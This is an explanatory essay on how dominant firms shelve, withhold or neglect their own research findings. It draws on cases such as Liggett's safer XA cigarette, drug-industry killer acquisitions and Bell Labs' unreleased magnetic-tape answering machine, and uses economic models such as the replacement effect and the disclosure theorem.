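# How dominant firms treat in-house research that threatens their business

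## What counts as a firm suppressing its own research?

Many large companies employ scientists and engineers, and some of what they find is bad for the company. They may invent a product that would replace the one the company sells, or learn that its existing product makes people ill. Historians, economists, lawyers and public-health researchers have studied how companies respond to such findings in industries including telephones, photography, oil, drugs, asbestos and social media. They describe behaviour ranging from deliberate concealment to ordinary misjudgement. The issue now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build the most capable AI systems pay for much of the research into how those systems fail and whom they may harm.

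Here, a dominant firm is one with enough market power that a new product or finding threatens profits it already earns. In-house research is work done by a company's own staff, or by contractors whose results it controls.

### The corporate laboratory and who owns its results

Knott and Vinokurova (2021), in *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms RD Productivity*, use a 1980s definition of a corporate laboratory as one that top management funds and guides and that takes on risky, slow projects tied to the firm's basic strategy. The definition excludes testing rooms and engineering departments that serve a single product line.

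Corporate research laboratories are not very old. In 1885 the head of American Bell Telephone's patent department was convinced that employing professional inventors "never will pay commercially". Firms then mostly bought patents from independent inventors and used what laboratories they had to check their purchases, as Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) recount in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*. Competition changed this. General Electric's hold on electric lighting rested on Thomas Edison's carbon-filament bulb. German chemists then developed rival lamps, and General Electric's competitor Westinghouse acquired the rights to one that was 50 percent more efficient. In 1900 General Electric set up one of the first American corporate research laboratories, partly to protect itself against other people's inventions.

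Arora and Belenzon (2023), in a shorter article also called *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, date the heyday of the corporate laboratory to between the 1930s and the 1980s. In the 1960s, scientists at the chemical company DuPont published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. Many firms have since withdrawn from science, and research's share of American business R&D spending fell from about 30 percent in 1985 to under 20 percent in 2015. AI is one of the fields where corporate laboratories still flourish.

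Dominant firms pay for research that may threaten their business mostly because they can afford to. Rivals can learn from what a company's scientists publish, so a company with few rivals loses less this way. Using firm-level data from the 1920s and 1930s, Arora, Belenzon and other economists found that companies in monopolistic or concentrated industries were more likely to do basic research. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for 1945 to 1980, when the leaders in corporate research also had greater market power. The companies best able to pay for open-ended research are therefore often the ones with the most to lose from its findings. Arora and colleagues also argue that research inside a company survives only if managers insulate it from the short-term demands of the business divisions. Scientists with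 that much freedom will sometimes pursue questions that no division manager would have chosen.

Scientists do not usually own the results of their research. A standard employment contract assigns an employee's inventions to the company and requires her to keep its information confidential. For outside contractors, the terms vary. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained*, a paper on industry influence over health research, lists among industry's strategies generous funding with restrictions on publication, an arrangement that gives the sponsor control of the results. The company can then publish the work, patent it, keep it as a trade secret or do nothing with it. American law is permissive about the last option. In 1908 the Supreme Court let the owner of a patent on a bag-making machine stop a competitor from using it, although the owner did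 not use the machine either. The judges held that an owner of property may use it or not "without question of motive". *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004), a legal study of unused inventions, traces that rule through later decisions into the present Patent Act.

### Suppression and its neighbours

The older legal literature, which Saunders and Levine quote, treats suppression as the shelving of an invention that others would like to make or use if they knew about it. That leaves out a finding that a product causes cancer, since such a finding is not an invention. It also leaves motive open, and motive is the point that people usually argue about. The following terms are broader in one respect and stricter in the other:

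- **Suppression** is a decision, by people who know a result, to keep it from being used or known because it threatens the business.
- **Shelving** is not developing an invention the firm has made, whether or not the firm publishes it.
- **Withholding** is keeping a finding, usually about harm, from the public, regulators or other scientists.
- **Neglect** is failing to pursue a result through misjudgement, inertia or poor expected returns, with no intent to hide it.

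Knowing that a firm shelved or withheld a result does not settle whether the firm suppressed it, because "suppression" and "neglect" describe why a result went unused or unpublished. Saunders and Levine list innocent reasons for leaving a patent unused: the invention does not work well enough, demand has gone, production costs too much, or something better has come along.

Shelving and withholding also do different kinds of harm. Shelving an invention deprives the public of progress and competition. In the 1970s Romanoff, an American caviar company, developed an artificial caviar as a defence against a Soviet one. It would have sold for a quarter of the price of the best real caviar, and Romanoff apparently never marketed it because it did not want to compete with itself. The only harm was that buyers paid more than they needed to. When a company withholds a finding that its product is dangerous,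 people go on using the product without the chance to decide whether the risk is worth it, and some get hurt.

The line is not always clear, because some shelved inventions would have protected health. Saunders and Levine describe a protein, invented at a government laboratory in Berkeley, that seemed likely to let patients take much smaller doses of Amgen's expensive anaemia drug. The laboratory's licensing officer said Amgen turned it down because it would have cut sales. If she was right, patients lost out, but the evidence is one informal email. The invention also came from outside Amgen, and a company that declines to buy an outsider's idea has not suppressed in-house research, though it may deserve criticism.

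### The forms it takes

A company can keep an unwelcome research result from having any effect in at least six ways, some of which are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

The hardest case to see is research that a firm never does. A company that never measures what its product does to people can truthfully say it has no evidence of harm. *Unveiling chemical industry secrets* (Dong and Gagnon, 2025), a review of studies based on chemical companies' internal documents, borrows the word "nescience" for the ignorance that results when nobody researches a risk, and distinguishes it from deliberate control of existing information. A firm can't suppress a result that nobody knows, so choosing which questions get staff, money and data is a separate practice, agenda selection, which requires different evidence from suppression.

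A stopped project leaves traces inside the company, such as a budget line that ends or a team that moves to other work, but outsiders rarely see them. Even insiders may disagree about what happened, because companies often cancel projects for ordinary reasons, and a study canceled because its early figures look bad can be very hard to tell from one that ran out of money.

A **withheld result** is at least a finished finding that the firm has on file. Withholding can be partial, since a regulator may hold a finding that almost nobody can use. For example, American chemical makers may label data they send to the Environmental Protection Agency as confidential business information, and Dong and Gagnon describe how the label can keep the data from the agency's own scientists.

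**A softened paper** is published, but only after the company's reviewers have cut a finding or weakened the wording. Readers see only the final text, so they can't compare it with the draft.

**A public contradiction** occurs when a company's spokesmen deny what its own researchers have found. Because the denial is already public, outsiders can notice the conflict once the internal finding comes out.

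A shelved invention is often the most visible form of suppression, because patents are published and anyone can check whether the product is on sale. The company's reason for not selling it stays private.

Public-health researchers' lists are longer because they also cover what companies do to other people's science. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviews 68 publications and identifies eight industries that repeatedly tried to influence science. *The Devil they Knew*, a study of documents from makers of the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS, sorts the evidence under six strategies, including suppressing unfavourable research, paying for favourable studies and shifting scientific standards.

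### Four tests for deliberate suppression

Suppression and neglect can look the same from outside, so a charge of suppression needs evidence of who knew what and why they acted. Four questions help most in telling the two apart. The examples are invented, and all concern a paint company whose chemist finds that a pigment causes rashes in children.

1. *Did the decision-makers know the result?* The chemist's report reaches the head of the paint division, who initials it, instead of lying unread in the chemist's drawer.
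2. *Is there a recorded decision?* The minutes of a meeting in March read "no further work on the pigment, no circulation of the report".
3. *Was the threat to the business a reason?* Someone has written "this would finish the nursery range" in the margin, and not "twelve children is too few to tell".
4. *Were outsiders kept ignorant?* A health inspector asks about skin reactions, and the company tells him that it has no data.

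The first test is essential, because researchers in a large company may know something its managers do not, and a manager cannot hide a report she has never seen. For the second, a recorded decision is strong evidence, but the lack of one proves little, because people who mean to hide something have good reason not to write it down. The motive in the third test need not be the only one, and seldom will be, but it has to be present. The fourth separates concealment from mere non-use. IBM's former research director told Arora and colleagues that the company played down its invention of the scanning tunnelling microscope to investors, for fear that its share price would fall, but the invention won a Nobel Prize, so it was not hidden from the world. A company can also pass the first three tests with an invention whose patent anyone may read. It has then suppressed the invention's use but not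 the knowledge of it, and others can build it once the patent expires.

Saunders and Levine describe a case that illustrates the tests. In the 1960s researchers at Liggett & Myers, an American cigarette maker, came to believe that they knew which parts of smoke caused cancer and how to remove them. With an outside consulting firm they developed a cigarette called XA. By 1979 the company itself had assessed XA as less carcinogenic, but it never sold the cigarette.

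There is little doubt that Liggett's project meets the first test, since the company itself had declared the work a success. On the second test, Liggett's assistant research director, James Mold, said that after 1975 a lawyer had to attend every meeting on the project, all paperwork had to go to the law department, and lawyers collected the notes afterwards. They also ordered him not to publish. On the third test, Mold said managers thought a safer cigarette "would seriously indict them" for having sold the other kind. He also said that Philip Morris, a larger firm, had threatened to "clobber" Liggett if it went ahead, but he heard this from Liggett's president, who had heard it from somebody at Philip Morris.

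The result of the fourth test is less clear. Liggett patented its process, and journalists noticed that the application described fewer cancers in mice. The company responded with a press release stating that nobody had ever established smoking as a cause of human cancer. By then it had spent about $10 million on research involving mice. XA was therefore a stopped project, a withheld result, a public contradiction and a shelved invention, even though its patent was published. Much of this account, however, comes from a complaint that the city of San Francisco filed against the tobacco companies in 1996, which presents only one side's case. Mold's testimony is specific and fits the rest, but the company had ended his project.

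### Which cases become known

The XA story came to light through a lawsuit, which is typical. Of the 18 studies of chemical companies in Dong and Gagnon's review, 15 used documents released through litigation, eight used archives and seven used leaked memos (many used more than one kind). An earlier review by the same researchers, *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents* (Gagnon and Dong, 2023), found 37 studies of drug companies. Almost all of them got most of their documents from legal proceedings, and four drew on whistleblowers.

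Each of these routes exposes only certain kinds of cases. A lawsuit requires victims who know they were harmed, can name the product responsible, and can find a lawyer. A mild harm, or one that appears thirty years later in people who never knew what they had breathed in, may lead to no lawsuit and hence no documents. A leak requires an employee who has seen the result and will risk a career over it. Archives open late, if at all, and contain only what somebody kept. The cases are therefore concentrated in a few companies and products. Half of the 18 chemical studies concern one company, Monsanto, and most of the others are about asbestos or PFAS, while the drug studies cover only a handful of products. Both reviews searched for work in other languages but ended up with only English-language studies.

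Evidence about motive is probably also thinner for shelved inventions than for concealed harms, whatever the companies actually did. In a suit over a dangerous product, what the managers knew and why they kept quiet can be central to the case, so lawyers search for that evidence. Under the 1908 rule, an American patent owner's reasons for not using an invention are mostly irrelevant, so lawyers have less reason to look for them, except in competition cases.

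Any list of suppressed research will miss the cases nobody discovered, and a list with loose standards will also include cases that do not belong. Saunders and Levine count among their suppressed inventions a 1936 carburettor that supposedly let cars travel more than 200 miles on a gallon of petrol, far more than any ordinary petrol car has managed since. They say they did not check whether the inventions in their study were any good. If the carburettor never worked as claimed, it fails the first test, because there was no result for anyone to know.

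Their study also shows how little one can learn from such a list. They found 40 documented cases, examined 20 closely, and tried to build a model to predict when suppression happens, but gave up because the circumstances varied too much. Their hunch that concentrated markets see more of it "appeared to be borne out", but they lacked the industry data to be sure. More data on the same 20 cases would not have given them a rate, because that also requires counting the companies that published an awkward result or put the invention on sale, and those companies don't end up in lawsuits over it. Measuring how often firms hide results takes a list of studies drawn up before the results were in, which does not exist for most industries. Drug trials are the main exception.

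## Why would a firm shelve or hide what its own laboratory found?

Shelving an invention wastes money the firm has already spent, and hiding a danger can make the eventual lawsuits worse. Economists have mostly explained both choices as simple profit calculations. Management scholars have added explanations in which no one intends to suppress the findings.

### Profits the firm already earns

Most economists start from Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor in a competitive industry. To illustrate with invented figures, a company's old product would earn $100 million over its life. Its laboratory proposes a new one that would earn $120 million, make the old one unsaleable and cost $50 million to develop. The company declines, because it would spend $50 million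 to gain only $20 million. An outsider with no old product to lose would gain the full $120 million for the same spending, so it goes ahead.

The economist Jean Tirole later called this the replacement effect, according to Gilbert's 2006 survey of the field, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. Arrow studied inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. If the saving is large enough, an inventor in a competitive industry collects all of the new monopoly profit, while a monopolist gains only the difference between the new profit and the old. If the saving is small, the old method limits what the inventor can charge, but Arrow showed that she still gains more than the monopolist, because a competitive industry sells more units and the saving applies to each of them. The gap between the two gains widens as the invention gets better, until it equals the monopolist's old profit.

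The company should count only the costs still to come. If the laboratory has already spent 35 of the 50, the company can gain 20 by spending another 15, so it should launch. The replacement effect therefore explains the shelving of a finished invention only when much expensive work remains or when the new product would earn less than the old one. Romanoff's artificial caviar, at a quarter of the price of the best real kind, may have been an example of the second case. A company that would earn 60 instead of 100 loses 40 by launching, even if the launch is free.

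Arrow's result is weaker for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. Gilbert notes that a monopolist may keep both products on sale and charge different buyers different prices. If the company in the illustration could earn 160 from the pair, it would gain 60 by spending 50, so it would go ahead. Gilbert concludes that economists can't say in general that a monopolist has less reason to invent new products. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes a model in which a monopolist gains more than a competitor would from adding a new product, if the new product is of higher quality than the old one.

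Managers who follow Arrow's arithmetic may never write down that they are protecting the old product. Their accounts will show a project with a poor expected return, which is also the usual innocent reason for dropping one. The test is whether the project would have been profitable for a company with no existing product to protect. In the illustration, such a company would have made a profit of 70.

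### When a rival is close behind

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in a 1982 article, *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*. Suppose a rival will develop the new product if the company doesn't, and competition will then cut the company's earnings from 100 to 30. If the company develops the product itself, it earns 120 instead of 30. That gain of 90 exceeds the 50 it spends on development, so it proceeds.

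The company will usually outbid the rival for the patent as well. Two competing sellers undercut each other, so together they earn less than one firm that controls both products. If the rival would earn 60 after entering, it will spend at most 60 to get the patent, while the company will spend up to 90 to keep the rival out. Gilbert and Newbery concluded that a monopoly tends to last because the monopolist patents first.

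But getting the patent and selling the product are separate decisions. Suppose 10 of the 50 pays for the research and the patent, and 40 for the factory and the launch. If the company does nothing, it keeps 30. If it develops and sells the product, it ends up with 120 less 50, or 70. If it patents the invention but doesn't use it, it still earns 100 from the old product and ends up with 90 after paying for the research and the patent, so shelving the invention is the most profitable choice. Economists call an unused patent like this a sleeping patent, and Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) credit Gilbert and Newbery with showing that an incumbent may want one. A dominant firm therefore has reason to do research when a rival threatens it, even if the replacement effect makes it better off not using what it finds.

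Economists have disputed since the 1980s whether a dominant firm has more incentive than a challenger to invent. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends enough is certain to get the invention. In models of that kind, according to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny lead lets the leading firm shut out its rival. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made success uncertain and found instead that the incumbent spends less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. The incumbent's old product keeps earning until somebody succeeds, so faster research partly serves to end that income sooner. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, then argued that the incumbent again has the stronger incentive if anyone may enter the race and the incumbent can commit to its spending in advance.

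The firm's incentives therefore depend heavily on how close its nearest competitor is. A firm with a secure monopoly, such as the Bell telephone company when its laboratory worked on magnetic recording, fits Arrow's case better than Gilbert and Newbery's.

### Customers, routines and beliefs

Three well-known studies of companies that mishandled new technology describe managers who were not trying to protect anything by keeping it off the market.

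In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen argued that good companies fail because they listen to their best customers. His main evidence came from the disk drive industry. By 1985 engineers at Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, had built working 3.5-inch prototypes. Seagate's marketing staff showed them to its main customers, desktop computer makers, who wanted more storage than the smaller drives offered. Seagate shelved the project. Conner Peripherals, a new firm, sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, who cared more about size and weight. The smaller drives eventually became good enough for desktops too. Christensen called this a dilemma because asking existing customers what they want is ordinary good management.

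Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) studied the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. In their account, a company's engineers organise themselves around the parts of the current product. Each team knows whom to talk to, what to pay attention to and how to solve the usual problems. When a new design uses much the same parts but connects them differently, these habits mislead the engineers. Kasper Instruments, an early leader, examined a new machine from Canon and judged it a copy of its own, missing the changes that made Canon's machine better. A case like this fails the first of the four tests for suppression, since managers can't suppress a result whose importance nobody in the company has understood.

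Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti (2000) studied Polaroid, the instant-photography company. Polaroid invested heavily in digital imaging during the 1980s, and by 1992 its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera. The company did not start selling the camera until 1996, when dozens of other firms were already selling theirs. Senior managers believed that a photography company makes its money on film and sells cameras cheaply to create demand for it, so a camera that used no film made no sense to them as a business. Kodak, a much larger film company, faced a similar problem with its own digital camera.

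None of these accounts requires an intention to hide anything, but they do not rule out the replacement effect, which later researchers found in two of the three industries. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) cites Henderson's own 1993 study of wafer-printing machines and Mitsuru Igami's 2017 study of disk drives, both of which found that fear of losing existing sales made established firms reluctant to innovate. Igami attributed at least 57 percent of the gap between established firms and newcomers to this fear. At Polaroid, a belief that the profit is in film is hard to separate from a wish to keep selling film, because either would lead a manager to write the same memo.

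If Arrow is right that managers are guarding the profits of an old product, they should become more willing to develop its replacement once those profits are about to disappear anyway, for example because a patent is expiring. If habit or mistaken beliefs were the cause, an expiring patent should not have this effect.

### Drug projects bought and ended

Cunningham and colleagues tested this in the drug industry, using projects that a company had bought rather than invented. Databases track a drug's development whoever owns it, so an outsider can compare the same project before and after a dominant firm gets control. That comparison is almost impossible for projects that never left the company's own laboratory.

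The American drug company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug with Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, alleged that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge to its Acthar monopoly".

To find out whether this was typical, the economists followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project targeting the same kind of disease by the same mechanism. In a given year, 13.4 percent of the overlapping projects showed continued development, against 17.5 percent of projects whose buyers had nothing similar, which made the overlapping projects 23.4 percent less likely to continue. Before the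 purchases, the two groups had been developed at the same pace.

Consistent with Arrow's argument, the drop appeared mainly in markets with few competing drugs, and mainly when the patent on the buyer's own drug still had a long time to run. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which American companies must notify the authorities before a purchase, and buyers ended far more of the projects in the deals just below that threshold.

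Cunningham and colleagues also checked several innocent explanations. Buyers keeping only the best of a target's several projects couldn't fully explain the result, which also held when the target had only one drug. Buyers didn't seem to want the technology, since their later drugs were chemically no closer to the ones they had bought. They didn't seem to want the scientists either, since only 22 percent of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did went on to file fewer patents. Nor did they seem to be picking up failing projects cheaply, since overlapping targets did not sell for less. Together these checks make a fairly strong case, though each leaves some room for doubt, particularly the one on inventors, because the researchers couldn't link individual inventors to the abandoned drugs.

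Their estimate of how often this happens rests on a bolder assumption, that overlapping deals come in just two kinds. In a "killer" acquisition the buyer always ends the project, and in any other overlapping deal the project continues at the ordinary rate of 17.5 percent. For the two kinds to average 13.4 percent, 23.4 percent of overlapping deals must be killers. Since 22.7 percent of all acquisitions overlap, killers make up 5.3 percent of the total, or about 46 a year. If the ordinary rate is instead the 19.9 percent at which unsold projects continue, the figures are 7.4 percent and 63 a year. The economists call these lower bounds, because some killers may continue a project for a while and because a buyer with a similar drug might otherwise develop the project faster. But the method counts the whole shortfall in continued projects as deliberate killing, even where a buyer meant to continue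 and only later noticed how much the new drug would take from the old one's sales.

The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation* (2024), which the consultancy Lear carried out, tried to count individual cases among drug-industry deals from 2014 to 2018 and got smaller numbers. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Commission study on Killer Acquisitions in Pharma*, 3,193 of 6,315 agreements had enough public information to examine, 240 of those involved overlapping research, and in 183 of the 240 at least one overlapping drug was then dropped. MLex's *Killer acquisition concerns highlighted by EU study of pharma sector* (2024) gives the final count as 89 deals that may have deserved scrutiny, just under 3 percent of the 3,193. The sample includes partnerships as well as purchases, so the percentage is not directly comparable with the American one. The law firm Freshfields, in *The Dark Side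 of the Moon*, read the study as offering "no conclusive evidence". That seems right for individual deals, since a company may have had a good but unpublished reason for dropping a drug. The American result is more persuasive because it compares large groups, so it doesn't depend on knowing why any particular project ended.

None of this shows that patients were worse off overall. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the prospect of selling to a large firm may encourage people to start drug projects, which could offset some of the loss.

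### When the finding is a harm

A firm may shelve an invention because selling it would amount to admitting that its existing products are harmful. According to a former Liggett research official, the company's managers feared that a safer cigarette would have this effect. Launching it would have reduced sales of their existing cigarettes and given smokers and their lawyers evidence about those already sold. Disclosing a finding of harm also amounts to an admission, but it brings no new product to earn revenue in return.

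In another example with invented figures, a company learns that its product injures some users. Disclosing this now would cost it 100 in lost sales, recalls and compensation. If it says nothing and the truth comes out later, it will lose 300, because more people will have been hurt and juries punish concealment. The expected cost of hiding the finding is therefore 300 multiplied by the chance of exposure, so hiding is cheaper if that chance is below one in three. This calculation includes injured users only as possible claimants, so someone who falls ill and never learns why adds nothing to the company's expected loss.

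Hiding a finding is more attractive when the cost of being caught would come later, and many diseases appear decades after the exposure that caused them. If the company would owe the 300 in twenty years and can earn 5 percent a year in the meantime, that 300 is worth only about 113 today. Hiding is then profitable unless the chance of being caught is above about 88 percent.

Individual managers make these decisions, however, and many will have left the company by the time the findings come out. Suppose that disclosure would cost the head of a division a $100,000 bonus, that exposure would cost her $300,000 in pay and reputation, and that she has a one in four chance of still being there when it happens. Even if exposure is certain, her expected loss from hiding the findings is $75,000, so she is better off keeping quiet. The company would lose three times as much by hiding them as by disclosing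 them. Shareholders have as much reason to object as customers, but they know no more about it than customers do. Fines or prison terms that still applied after managers left would change her calculation, if she believed they would be enforced.

Her successor inherits a worse problem. Five years on, disclosure might cost 200, because the company would also have to explain the delay, and later exposure might cost 400. Hiding the finding is now cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Suppose the successor thinks the chance is 40 percent. He would have disclosed at the start, when the expected cost of hiding was 120 (40 percent of 300) and disclosure cost only 100. Now the expected cost of hiding is 160 (40 percent of 400) and disclosure costs 200, so he keeps the secret. A concealment can therefore outlast the managers who would have had a reason to start it, even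 if no later manager is especially wicked.

Few managers would do such a calculation explicitly, and the chance of exposure is a guess. A manager who doubts the study will guess low, since a false finding is unlikely to be proved in court, and a manager whose bonus depends on the product has some incentive to doubt the study. Even the manager may find it hard to tell whether the doubt comes from good faith or self-interest.

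### Why buyers do not assume the worst

The calculations above assume that a firm loses nothing by staying silent. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, a firm that stays silent loses everything it hoped to gain by hiding what it knows. This result is often called the disclosure theorem or the unravelling result.

Suppose five firms each have a study of their own product. Buyers who had read the studies would pay 100, 75, 50, 25 and nothing for the five products. If every firm keeps quiet, buyers can't tell the products apart and pay the average, 50. The firms with the 100 and 75 products then publish, because they can get more. Buyers now know that the remaining products are worth 50, 25 or nothing, and they offer the new average of 25. The firm with the 50 product publishes, which lowers the average to 12.5, so the firm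 with the 25 product publishes too. Only the last firm is still silent, so buyers know its product is worth nothing to them.

If this worked in practice, nobody would gain by hiding bad news. But it depends on strong assumptions: firms may stay silent but not lie, publishing is free, and buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. Most importantly, buyers must know that each firm has a study. In 1985, the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed what happens when they don't.

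A firm can hide a bad result more easily if some firms have no results to publish. The market might also include five firms whose products have the same range of values but who have never done a study. Buyers know that half of the ten firms have studies, but not which half. The firms whose studies show values of 100, 75 and 50 still publish. The other two stay silent, as do the five without studies, whose products are worth 50 on average. The seven silent firms' products are worth 275 in all, so buyers pay about 39 for each. A firm that knows its product is worthless gets 39 for it, while firms that don't know their products' value get 39 for products worth 50 on average. If only one firm in ten had a study, silent firms would get about 48, so hiding a bad study is safer when fewer firms have studies.

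This is why it matters what a company says when asked about its research. The paint company that told a health inspector it had no data was claiming to be one of the ignorant firms, and he had no way to check. If he had known the study existed, he could have inferred most of what he wanted to know from the company's refusal to hand it over. A public register of drug trials works partly in this way, because outsiders learn that a study exists before anyone has seen the result.

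Buyers don't always assume the worst when a firm stays silent, even when they have good reason to. In 2000 the economist Alan Mathios published a study of salad dressings before and after American law required nutrition labels. Every maker knew how much fat its dressing contained, and buyers could have guessed that the makers knew. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings carried labels and most of the fattiest ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost a significant share of the market once the labels appeared, which suggests that buyers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

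The theorem also assumes that the people who would be harmed are the ones deciding whether to buy. Someone who drinks from a river below a chemical works is not the firm's customer, so the firm would lose few sales even if everyone understood what its silence meant.

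## Did the Bell telephone monopoly bury magnetic recording?

For much of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, ran most of the telephone lines in the United States. In the mid-1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at their research arm, Bell Labs, built a machine that answered the telephone and recorded the caller's message on magnetic tape, but the company decided not to sell it.

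The law professor Tim Wu made the episode famous in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, an excerpt from his 2010 book *The Master Switch*. He wrote that AT&T ordered the laboratory to stop all research into magnetic storage, and that Hickman's work stayed concealed "for more than sixty years". Wu relied on the historian Mark Clark, who had found Hickman's notebook and the managers' memoranda in the Bell archives and published them in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993). The memoranda support most of Wu's story, but he is wrong that the work stayed concealed for sixty years.

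### What Hickman built

The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen invented magnetic recording in 1898. His machine, the telegraphone, drew a steel wire past an electromagnet that carried the current from a microphone or telephone line, and the electromagnet left a magnetic pattern along the wire. When the wire ran past the magnet again, the pattern produced a copy of the original current, which a listener could hear through a telephone receiver. The telegraphone sold badly. *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995), a history of the machine, estimates that the American company selling it sold no more than about 170 wire machines in total, and attributes the failure partly to poor management.

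Hickman's first job at Bell Labs was to work on a telegraphone. He suggested replacing its wire with thin steel tape, which he said "did not require much brain" in a 1978 letter to his great-niece. *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999) published the letter. Poulsen had already proposed steel tape in a 1900 patent, but Hickman added a better way of magnetising it.

A wire twists as it runs, so Poulsen's successors had to space their magnets along its length. The magnetic field then spread over a stretch of wire, and unless the wire moved very fast, the magnet distorted sounds it had just recorded. Hickman, in *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape*, put the usual speed at six to ten feet a second. Because tape doesn't twist, Hickman could place two magnetic poles directly opposite each other, run a strip one or two thousandths of an inch thick between them, and magnetise it through its thickness.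 The field hardly spread, so he could run the tape at 16 inches a second and still record frequencies up to 8,000 cycles a second. For speech, 8 inches a second was often enough. A nine-inch coil held half an hour of sound at the higher speed.

During recording, one pair of magnets first magnetised the tape as strongly as possible in one direction, which also erased any earlier recording. A second pair then applied a steady field in the opposite direction, just strong enough to return the tape to neutral when nobody was speaking. The voice current strengthened or weakened that field, leaving each point on the tape slightly magnetised in one direction or the other. The user could play the recording immediately and reuse the tape, which suited telephone messages.

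Wu says Hickman's answering machine stood about six feet tall and dates it to early 1934, though he gives early 1935 in a later column for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. If nobody picked up the phone, the machine beeped and recorded the caller. Americans had been able to buy answering machines based on the phonograph since the early 1920s, according to *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections*. Hickman's was new because it used magnetic tape.

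### What the managers feared

In the memoranda, which Wu quotes from Clark, managers predicted that the mere knowledge that people could record calls would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone". They expected businessmen to worry that someone might use a recorded conversation to undo a written contract. They also thought that many callers discussed obscene or ethically dubious matters and would stop if they might be recorded. In his later column, Wu repeats an estimate from Clark that about two-thirds of all calls were of this kind, but he doesn't explain its basis.

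This is a variant of the replacement effect. Hickman's machine would not have replaced the telephone, and it might have brought in some revenue by taking calls that nobody answered. The managers weighed that revenue against the calls they expected to lose. Because their monopoly was secure, they could safely reject the machine as long as they also controlled what customers connected to their lines.

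Wu calls the managers' view "delusional", and people did keep using the telephone after recorders became common. But the managers could not have known this in 1934. Their worry about privacy was not absurd, and a federal regulator later accepted part of it.

### What was published, shown and sold

Hickman published his work on magnetic recording during the period when Bell was supposedly concealing it. His article "Delayed Speech" appeared in the laboratory's magazine in June 1933, and the magazine ran another article on the subject, by R. F. Mallina, in March 1935. The *Bell System Technical Journal* printed Hickman's full technical paper, the source of the figures above, in April 1937. The paper includes circuit settings, diagrams of the magnets and a reading list of mostly German work. Hickman discussed commercial uses only in general terms and did not mention an answering machine or recording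 telephone calls.

In 1936 Bell Labs also built a small recorder with an endless loop of tape that let exhibition visitors hear how they sounded over the telephone. The audio engineer Semi Begun reports in *Magnetic Recording Equipment* (1949) that the company showed it in many places, including the New York World's Fair, where AT&T also demonstrated a two-channel recorder for stereophonic sound. In 1940 Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, began making a steel-tape recorder called the Mirrophone, intended for voice training and for weather announcements over the telephone.

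This record is hard to reconcile with an order to stop all magnetic research soon after Hickman's demonstration. Articles can appear years after the work they describe, but a machine built in 1936 and a product made in 1940 must have involved later work. Perhaps the order was narrower than Wu's summary suggests, or managers relaxed it. None of the machines that Bell showed or sold recorded a customer's calls.

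The answering machine and the managers' reasons for dropping it seem to have stayed private until Clark found the documents. That secrecy lasted at most 59 years, from early 1934 to his 1993 article. Clark's claim that management had "hidden" the laboratory's technical successes is too strong for the recording method. The evidence fits his other charge much better, that AT&T "refused to develop magnetic recording for consumer use" and discouraged others from doing so.

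### Other companies' machines

AT&T could keep other makers' answering machines off its network even without patents on them. Bell's tariffs, the prices and conditions of service it filed with regulators, included "foreign attachment" rules that barred customers from connecting any device the company had not supplied or approved. Some versions let the company remove the device or cut off the customer's service.

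Because of AT&T's opposition, Americans could use the phonograph answering machines of the 1920s only on private telephone systems inside large firms. Morton writes in *Answering Machines* that automatic machines were widely used in Europe while AT&T, which saw them as a threat, banned them in the United States. According to the website Recording History, AT&T offered a substitute from 1936. A small business could forward its calls to a private answering service, whose switchboard operators wrote down the messages. The service was expensive, but it used AT&T's equipment and made no recordings.

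During the Second World War, the Army and Navy wanted accurate records of orders and figures given over the telephone, and the Bell companies stopped enforcing their ban on recorders. By early 1946 manufacturers estimated that about 19,000 of their telephone recorders were in use, including some 5,700 sold to the Army and Navy. These machines recorded on cylinders, disks, belts or wires. They mostly recorded whole conversations, though some users had them take messages for people who were out.

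The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate calls, then investigated how telephone recording should be handled. Its March 1947 report is in the file of a White House legal memo, Roberts (1983), in *Telephone Recording Inquiry*. By then the Bell companies no longer opposed recorders as such. They told the commission that their attachment rules were much older than telephone recorders and existed mainly for other purposes, but also helped to protect privacy. They proposed connecting callers through a special operator, who would announce that the conversation might be recorded.

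The recorder makers replied that telephone calls had never been very private. They had a point, since the Bell companies themselves supplied equipment that let a stenographer listen in silently and take notes. About 3,600 of these devices were in service. The companies answered that some loss of privacy did not justify a more serious one.

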